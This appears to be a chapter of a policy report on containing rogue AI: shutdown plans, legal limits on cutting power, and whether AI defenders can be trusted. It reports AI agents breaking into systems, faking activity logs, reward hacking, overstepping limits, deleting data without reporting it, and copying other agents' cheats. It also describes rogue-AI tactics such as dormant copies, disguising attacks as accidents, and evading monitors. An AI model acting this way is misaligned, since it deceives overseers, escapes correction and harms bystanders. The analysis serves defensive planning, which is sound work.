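*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for such emergencies and lists five things an advanced AI would depend on: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though it might survive in one region with fewer. The list is ordered roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do, from least to most.

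The plan has three classes of response, and each treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance by an AI.

| Class | Scale | Against an accident | Against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying compute, joint action with other countries |
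| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above Class 0, since an AI that has got beyond one data center has probably reached many.

In an accident, no AI is working against people. For example, many AI systems might compete for money or electricity faster than anyone can intervene. Breaking the links between them ends the problem, so an automatic circuit breaker that is easy to reset works well. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install similar devices for AI now with fairly little political difficulty.

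A hostile AI would adapt to the breaker and resume once someone reset it. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating against such an AI in deliberate steps, with more senior officials authorizing the harsher ones. Each step stays in force until responders verify that the threat is gone. Automatic triggers are also too risky for most Class 2 measures. A trigger that misfired on one day in 10,000 would black out a country about once every 27 years.

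Responders therefore need to know which kind of incident they face, but the framework does not cover detection or verification. A rogue AI might disguise an attack as an accident to get operators to reset the breaker quickly.

### Removing the AI before lifting restrictions

Containment stops an AI from acting freely but may leave copies of it intact. If officials restore the networks too early, any surviving copies can spread again. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could prepare for containment by leaving dormant copies on ordinary devices, and that it would return having learned from its first attempt.

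Even a very thorough search can miss enough copies for the AI to spread again. Suppose an AI has 10,000 copies and responders have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. On average they will miss ten. If those ten start doubling every day once the restrictions end, there will be about 10,000 again in ten days.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a restricted "safe mode" while responders check them. Responders could also use AI systems to hunt for the remaining copies of the rogue AI. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment, or leaving some restrictions in place forever, would give nearly complete confidence in the shutdown, but Gruetzemacher expects governments to take such steps only after a disaster that came close to threatening humanity's survival.

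### Shutting down the internet

An AI that copies itself between countries needs a network, so an obvious Class 1 measure is to take the network away. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three methods the United States might use to do this alone and at short notice, and none looks reliable.

One option is to stop the large backbone networks from announcing the routes that traffic should follow. This could make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of almost all these networks at once, and many are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

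Another option is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the more practical approach. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once saved copies of the records expired. But people use names because they are easier to remember than numbers. An AI could use the numbers, so this method might hinder people more than the AI.

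The third method is to physically disconnect the equipment. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

A partial shutdown could at least slow the AI's spread. Amazon Ergo's 1,100 gigabytes take about 15 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At a hundredth of that speed, they take about a day. If copying speed limits the AI's growth, the slower connection would give responders much more time, but it would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating, because short messages need hardly any bandwidth.

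The harm to everyone else would be severe, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants all rely on the internet. People would still have to remove the AI, since none of the three methods would do that, and they would rely on the internet too.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area without a blast on the ground. Vermeer considered this option because a single country could use it quickly and, with enough warheads, almost anywhere.

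The strongest electromagnetic pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, or 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, which can destroy small components. But a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field to about a tenth, and many large data centers have similar protection. Long power lines collect far more of the pulse's energy, so the attack might wreck the grid but leave many of the AI's servers running on their own generators.

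It would also take many warheads. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, and a bigger bomb hardly helps. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attacker would have to space out the detonations, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

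Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for the start of a war and retaliate. Even if they did not, the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, at least for a worldwide attack. Vermeer suggests that officials who know which buildings the AI is in would probably do better to cut the power.

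### Cutting power to a data center

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the power quickly. The paper mainly considers a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. If an AI threatened civilization, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

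In one example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false activity logs. The model's original developer doesn't control this version and can't switch it off.

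Cutting power from the grid is the last of six steps that Colgan and colleagues describe.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Developer or the company using it | It hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' hardware |
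| Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Order networks to disconnect the site | Internet and data center companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility or grid operator | The site has backup power, or the AI moves abroad |

A capable AI would try to make the earlier steps fail together, for example by deceiving the people who could order them.

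Officials would also have to find the AI, and far more sites could run a model than could train one. The two servers that hold a copy of Ergo draw roughly 20 kilowatts, so cutting off a 100-megawatt data center to stop them would shut down thousands of times as much equipment belonging to other customers.

Backup power is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site supplies kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Citing the state's environment department, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that a substation fire there left data centers on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. Data centers can also disconnect themselves from the grid, because their equipment often switches to batteries and generators when the voltage dips. On 22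 July 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of data center demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

PJM is considering rules that would keep data centers connected through such disturbances, because losing so much demand at once can destabilize the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon. An order to cut off many data centers at once could cause the same instability, so grid operators would need a plan for it.

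Some sites will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, plan to use on-site power as their main supply. When the gas turbines failed at a small off-grid data center in Virginia, it ran on diesel generators. Someone would have to turn off such generators at the site, so officials would need the operator's help or a way to act without it.

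If the companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity rules were not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently because its computers are harming people far away. By the time a court acted, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere. At 10 gigabits a second, Ergo would need only those 15 minutes to do so. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power probably won't work against an AI that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

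The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them for other purposes. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October 2026 order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use their backup supplies, which relieves the grid but leaves the computers running. Klass and Owen (2026) describe in *The President and the Power Grid* how the Trump administration used powers meant for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president might try to stretch these powers to disconnect a data center, but a utility that doubted the order was legal could delay for hours while it consulted its lawyers.

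### Shutdown proposals in late 2026

Companies have made more progress on stopping AI systems they still control. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its emergency procedure. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic in severe cases.

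The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a customer's whole account, and block the credentials the agent uses. This could contain an incident early, but it would not reach copies on computers outside the customer's control.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. Naming a decision-maker in law would not by itself shut off the generators that power the AI.

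Building the off switch into chips would avoid some of these problems. The Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that advanced chips stop working without a valid license, much like the renewable permission that Hendrycks and colleagues later recommended. Krueger (2026) also argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that stopping AI means targeting the chips. A lapsed license would stop a chip whether its power came from the grid or a generator. But chips already in use would need new protections before anyone could rely on this, and countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced chips.

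### Choosing a response before knowing who attacked

A working off switch helps only if officials can decide when to use it. RAND explored this problem in Robot Insurgency, the cyberattack exercise mentioned earlier. It ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In two-hour sessions, they played the president's senior security advisers.

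The exercise opens with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and critical infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
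- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

A government that had begun mobilizing against China would find it very hard to ask for China's help a few days later. The exercise then jumps ahead a week and reveals that AI agents carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. An AI that doubled every day would grow 128-fold in that week.

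Participants said the government had little ability to shut down selected machines, and they did not know which ones to unplug first. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could start on these before investigators knew who was behind the attack.

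In four short sessions with an invented scenario, experienced people who had to make decisions found that they lacked trusted communications and an existing channel to China, among other things. The sessions cannot predict what a government would do, but they are better evidence of gaps like these.

### Settling authority in advance

Making a decision can take up most of the time available for a response. In the earlier example, a reserve had 2.3 days, or about 56 hours, before a breach that doubled daily outgrew it. If detection and deployment take 12 hours each, officials have about 32 hours to decide. A court order that takes three days would come too late even if detection and deployment were instant.

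Officials may hesitate for good reason, because a mistaken shutdown could kill people. Suppose an unopposed rogue AI would do harm H, a shutdown would do harm C and would work with probability q, and officials think there is a probability p that the threat is real. Ordering the shutdown is then worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

If H is 100 and the shutdown works half the time, officials should be at least 80 percent sure before accepting a harm of 40 from the shutdown itself. If that harm is only 10, 20 percent is enough. If it is 60, they should not order the shutdown even if they are certain. An electromagnetic pulse looks unattractive because it would do great harm and might well fail. The rule is crude, since it ignores partial success and the chance to learn more by waiting, but it shows why officials can order a less harmful shutdown sooner, since they need less certainty.

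A shutdown is easier to order when hospitals can work on paper and power companies can operate switches by hand. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who expect manageable harm are more likely to act, and that this might even deter an AI from trying to take control. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests that regulators require AI providers to keep weaker, safer models ready to replace a dangerous one that is shut down.

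Governments can also decide beforehand who may order each step, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and who reviews it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this inside one company by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. A public version could let a named official order a data center to isolate suspect servers for a few hours while a judge considers a longer order. Cutting power to a whole region would require stronger evidence and more senior approval. Vermeer also favors planning with other countries in advance, because they could then coordinate local shutdowns instead of one country trying to act worldwide.

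The Dutch flood defenses held under one commander in 1672 and failed under a commission in 1787, which may favor having a single decision-maker. But giving one person such power carries risks. Participants in two of the RAND sessions worried about the security and civil rights implications of building shutdown switches into many products. A government could use the switches to silence opponents, and a rogue AI might gain control of them, as it might with chip licenses. Time limits and independent review would help against government abuse. Switches that someone has to operate by hand on site would be harder for an AI to seize but slower to use.

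## Whether AI defenders can be relied on

A commander who holds troops in reserve normally assumes that they are loyal and can march when ordered. Neither assumption is safe for AI defenders, which are AI systems that look for intruders or repair software, and might one day hunt for copies of a rogue AI. Today's AI agents sometimes cheat at their tasks or ignore limits that people have set. Even a perfectly loyal defender may have to wait for permission to act, as the German armor did in Normandy, and people have good reason to require that permission when they can't fully trust the defender.

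### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made an early case against relying on AI defenders in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes argued that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop ones that had escaped control.

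The first premise is that attacking may be easier than defending, partly because a rogue AI may need only one route to succeed. It is less clear how far this holds in any one field. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected arguments that cyber operations favor attackers and others that they favor defenders. It found reasons to examine separately how AI might affect each one.

The second premise is that people may not trust good AIs enough to let them do what defense requires. A trustworthy AI and one that only appears trustworthy can behave identically until the stakes are high. Cautious officials would therefore restrict both, leaving the good one of little use.

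Byrnes also expects responsible organizations to be reluctant to use AI aggressively. They care about laws, public opinion and the risk of a terrible mistake, and a rogue AI might not care about any of these.

Defenders have limited resources, and they must keep working for as long as people can build new AIs that might escape. Even if a rogue AI had only a 2 percent chance of overcoming them in any year, the chance that one would succeed within 30 years would be about 45 percent.

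Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems. The remaining options were extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a huge defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people could not correct or switch them off. Byrnes thought governments and companies were unlikely to do any of these. A friendly AGI that nobody could switch off would not have to wait for permission, but people would have no remedy if they had misjudged it.

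The argument is most convincing for an AI so capable that defenders could not recover from one defeat. Against weaker systems, defenders can sometimes lose and learn from it. Hugging Face lost control of several clusters in July 2026 and still removed the intruders, using AI that had no unusual freedom. But the intruding agents were looking for test answers, not trying to defeat humanity, so the case is weak evidence about the AGIs Byrnes had in mind.

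### What the law lets a defender do

An AI that faithfully obeys its operator is also bound by the operator's legal limits, because the operator is liable for what the AI does. Those limits depend on who the operator is.

| Operator | Where its AI could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | On its clients' systems | Little authority anywhere else |
| Police | Within one country | Usually needs evidence of a crime |
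| Army | Abroad | Other countries may treat its actions as an act of war |
| Intelligence service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could start a wider conflict |

A rogue AI can ignore all these boundaries. It can use servers in any country and use stolen money to pay for help. If it gained power mainly by lawful means, such as trading or persuasion, the police might have no grounds to act until very late.

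Hugging Face's experience shows the limits of what a private defender can do. The company could expel the agents from its servers, but the agents were running on OpenAI's systems, and only OpenAI could stop them there. OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened. Another owner might refuse because it thought its AI was harmless or wanted it to succeed. Responders would then need help from a government, whose authority to shut systems down is uncertain.

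Obeying the law has advantages too. A lawful defender can ask banks to freeze accounts, get records from cloud companies and hire people openly, while a rogue AI that wants to stay hidden has to avoid attention. New laws could let defensive AI enter other people's computers in an emergency, but those laws would also have to deal with mistakes and with governments using the power to spy.

### Sending one AI after another

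The most ambitious kind of AI defender would hunt a rogue AI across the world's networks and destroy it. Vermeer calls this a "hunter/killer" AI in a RAND study that also covers internet shutdowns and electromagnetic pulse. It would be the clearest example of a mobile reserve because it could follow the rogue AI anywhere.

A hunter/killer would need abilities similar to its target's and freedom to operate on other people's computers to have much chance of winning. Those same abilities and that freedom would also make losing control of it most dangerous. Vermeer mainly worries that the hunter might go rogue, or that the original rogue AI might take it over. Officials would also struggle to test it beforehand, because a realistic test would need a capable AI to hunt and a network large enough to hunt it in.

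### Ways to need less trust

Much defensive work doesn't require a loyal AI, because people can check the results before using them. If an AI patches a flaw in a hospital's software, engineers can confirm that the known attack no longer works, run the usual tests, and install the patch on one machine before the rest. Similarly, a machine-checked proof is valid regardless of the motives of the AI that wrote it.

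Checks like these are only as reliable as their tests. An AI can write code that passes a test without fixing the problem the test was meant to detect, and studies have found current agents doing this. Checking also takes time that responders may not have, so it suits repairs better than deciding whether to disconnect a server while an intruder is using it.

Some jobs also need only a narrow tool. Software that compares DNA orders with known pathogens doesn't need to make long-term plans or use the internet, so it has little chance to betray anyone. But a narrow tool lacks some of the breadth that makes a reserve valuable.

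Defenders should also have far more computing power than a rogue AI that has just escaped. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips, enough to run about 70,000 copies of a model the size of Amazon Ergo. The rogue AI with 10,000 copies in the earlier example would need about a seventh of that capacity. Defenders also have source code, network records and permission to install repairs. These advantages partly address Byrnes's point about resources, though companies would have to take the chips from paying customers and divide them among many possible targets.

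Organizations can save time by authorizing AI defenders in advance to take limited actions that are easy to reverse. Suppose an AI monitors 10,000 office computers and wrongly disconnects ten each day. If staff can reconnect a computer in 15 minutes, the mistakes cause a total of two and a half hours of downtime a day. If the AI instead wipes the computers and rebuilding each one takes five hours, the total is 50 hours. It makes sense to let the AI disconnect a computer on its own but require a person's approval before it wipes one.

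### How often agents cheat

How much checking AI defenders need depends partly on how often they misbehave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored or defined instead of doing what the user wanted.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. An AI responder that cleaned up a hospital's network in the same way could do more damage than the intruder.

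The table's last column shows the chance of at least one cheat in ten tasks, if every task were as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios and the results were independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 34% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% | 57–89% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% | 84–99.7% |
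| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | More than 99.9% |

The range shows that capable models do not inevitably cheat. But with so few scenarios, the exact figures are uncertain, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Any such count may also be too low. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own cyber tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

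Open-weight models are the ones an organization can be sure of using in an emergency, but they may also need the closest supervision. Hugging Face had to analyze the intrusion into its systems with a Z.ai model because hosted models refused to process the attack logs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among those that cheated most.

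A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. An AI that analyzes an intruder's files is constantly exposed to this. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheat more than the leaders, were among the best at resisting it. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 percent of the time.

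None of the agent studies described here tested AI defenders against an actual rogue AI. The agents did jobs such as programming, with no intelligent opponent trying to mislead them. Defenders would probably share the weaknesses these studies found, but the studies don't show how often those weaknesses would decide a real contest.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A large response would probably use teams of agents, and a team can act less safely than one agent on its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with five Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to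 keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, that came to

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The task therefore measured which goal the agents favored when they had to choose.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest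 gap, at three points.

Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole finished program. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the harm or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, a single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

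Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these two steps raised the team's average sepsis score by 32 points. A team of AI responders could be set up the same way, with one agent responsible for confirming that the intruder is gone and the hospital still works. But the team would then depend heavily on that agent, so people should check its work most carefully.

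All the models came from one developer, Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers, and the agents were cooperative. The result still resembles a familiar human failure, in which one team does not grasp what another has seen. The same failure hampered OpenAI in July.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could fail the test honestly, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

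When working alone, 7 percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

This matters for using one AI to check another. The reviewer did its job almost perfectly, but the bad example still did harm because other agents could read it. A response team might do better to keep rejected work out of the shared record.

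Warnings reduced cheating. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest warning, and two after a second. Starting again with a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, 39 percent cheated, not much above the 32 percent for agents whose first problem had an empty record.

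The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Training that does not carry over

Developers use alignment training to try to make models behave as intended. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this training often generalizes poorly. Lindsey also wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. An attack by a rogue AI would be very unlike most of the situations in a model's training, so a defender's good behavior at ordinary work is weak evidence of how it would behave during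 an attack.

Supervision may also get harder. People often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

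Real incidents suggest how a defender might go wrong without hostile intent. In the summer of 2026, besides the three test runs in which Anthropic's models compromised real organizations, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a separate AISI test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. When AISI later replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, though when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

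Removing an intruder is also a narrow task, and a defender with the same weakness might break into a bystander's server to complete it. This is another reason to limit which systems a defender can access, as well as which actions it is allowed to take.

### When one flaw disables many defenders

If most defenders run on the same few models, one flaw could disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Cybersecurity had one in July 2024, without any attacker, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

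Suppose each AI model has an independent 5 percent chance of having a flaw that lets an attacker disable every defender running on it, and that equal numbers of organizations use each available model.

| Number of models | Some defenders fail | At least half fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |

Using more models leaves the average loss at 5 percent of defenders in every row, but it makes small failures more common and total failure extremely unlikely. This is better if the surviving defenders can help the others, and worse if losing any single organization would be catastrophic.

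The last column is too optimistic because models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. If there were also a 1 percent chance of a flaw that all models share, the chance of total failure could not fall below 1 percent, however many models the defenders used. Vaid's experiments suggest that agents that read each other's work can also spread a fault to models that did not start with it.

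The risk is even greater if the rogue AI is a version of a widely used model. The training that gave it harmful goals may have given the same tendencies to defenders built on that model, and the rogue AI could study their weaknesses by examining itself. Responders would be wise to use a different developer's model against it, but they can do so only if they have tested and approved one beforehand.

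Using a wider variety of models can mean including less reliable ones, however. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's best cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. A less reliable model can still be useful as a second opinion. For example, it could raise an alarm when it disagrees with the main defender but have no permission to change anything itself. Simple software and people who can work without AI are also useful backups, because they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as an AI model.

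## How fixed barriers buy time for a response

A barrier that an attacker can get around may still slow the attack, warn the defenders, or push the attacker onto a route that takes longer or is easier to watch. This helps only if someone uses the time or acts on the warning. In 2026 AI companies gave defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, which offers a first look at how well defenders use a head start.

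### Delay, warning and detours

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed attackers' access to the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview by withholding the model from general release. It expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so the delay would be temporary, but it let software makers look for flaws first. Even a very short head start can be enough. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew.

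A barrier gives warning if attempts to get past it leave records that someone reads. Under NSTM-6, screening tools will report flagged DNA orders to authorities such as the FBI, so an order that no supplier fills could still expose a plot. Companies that host AI models can get similar warnings from their usage records. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. They had persuaded its model to bypass its safeguards and were using it against about 30 organizations. Over the next ten days the company closed their accounts and alerted victims and authorities. The safeguards had not prevented a few successful break-ins, but the usage records still alerted the company to the attacks. A rogue AI running on hijacked servers would leave no such records with a model company, though the servers' owners might notice the load.

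Defenders can also fail to use a warning. OpenAI saw signs in May and July 2026 that its test agents were getting around their restrictions, but it did not connect these signs in time to protect Hugging Face.

Detours are harder to document, because attackers rarely explain why they chose a route. In autumn 2026, Britain's NCSC saw attackers using open models and resold access. Account checks and safeguards on the best hosted models probably pushed some of them to these alternatives, although open models are also cheaper. The detour helped defenders because those attacks were noisy and easy to detect.

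A longer route can give defenders more chances to notice an attacker, even if it is no easier to watch. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing an attacker on any given day. An attack that takes ten days stays hidden with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If a barrier forces the attacker onto a 30-day route, that probability falls to about 21 percent. If nobody is watching the longer route, the attacker stays hidden either way, and defenders don't know they have 20 more days to respond.

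### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET applied this reasoning to the spread of AI. She calls the time lag between the best models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. For example, training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

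Toner therefore separates two goals that policymakers often confuse. One is to limit who can build the most advanced models. Building them takes enormous data centers, which governments can find. The other is to keep everyone from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. This second goal gets harder every year, just as nuclear inspections would if a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

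Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. If a capability will be widely available in 12 months and defenders notice it only after nine, they have three months to prepare. Noticing it three months earlier helps them as much as delaying its spread by three months, without restricting anyone.

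Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and does not present it as a solution to AI takeover. A rogue AI may appear before its abilities spread. One that escapes from the company that trained it has the newest abilities from its first day, while most defenders still have older models. The buffer is more useful against a rogue AI that someone later builds from an open-weight model, because defenders will have seen similar abilities before.

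### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues had already proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models. They define it as reducing the harm society should expect from a given AI ability, without changing the ability or who has it. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three stages by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its consequences.

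The table adapts one of their examples, an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, to a rogue AI trying to cut off a city's electricity.

| Stage | What people could do | What changes when the attacker is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: stop the attempt | Check who rents servers, and keep grid controls off the public internet | Prison does not frighten it, though discovery might |
| Defend: keep the power on | Find and patch flaws with AI, and share signs of intrusion between utilities | It may attack many utilities before they can share anything |
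| Remedy: limit the damage | Run hospitals on backup power, and restart the grid from a rehearsed plan | It may attack again during the repairs |

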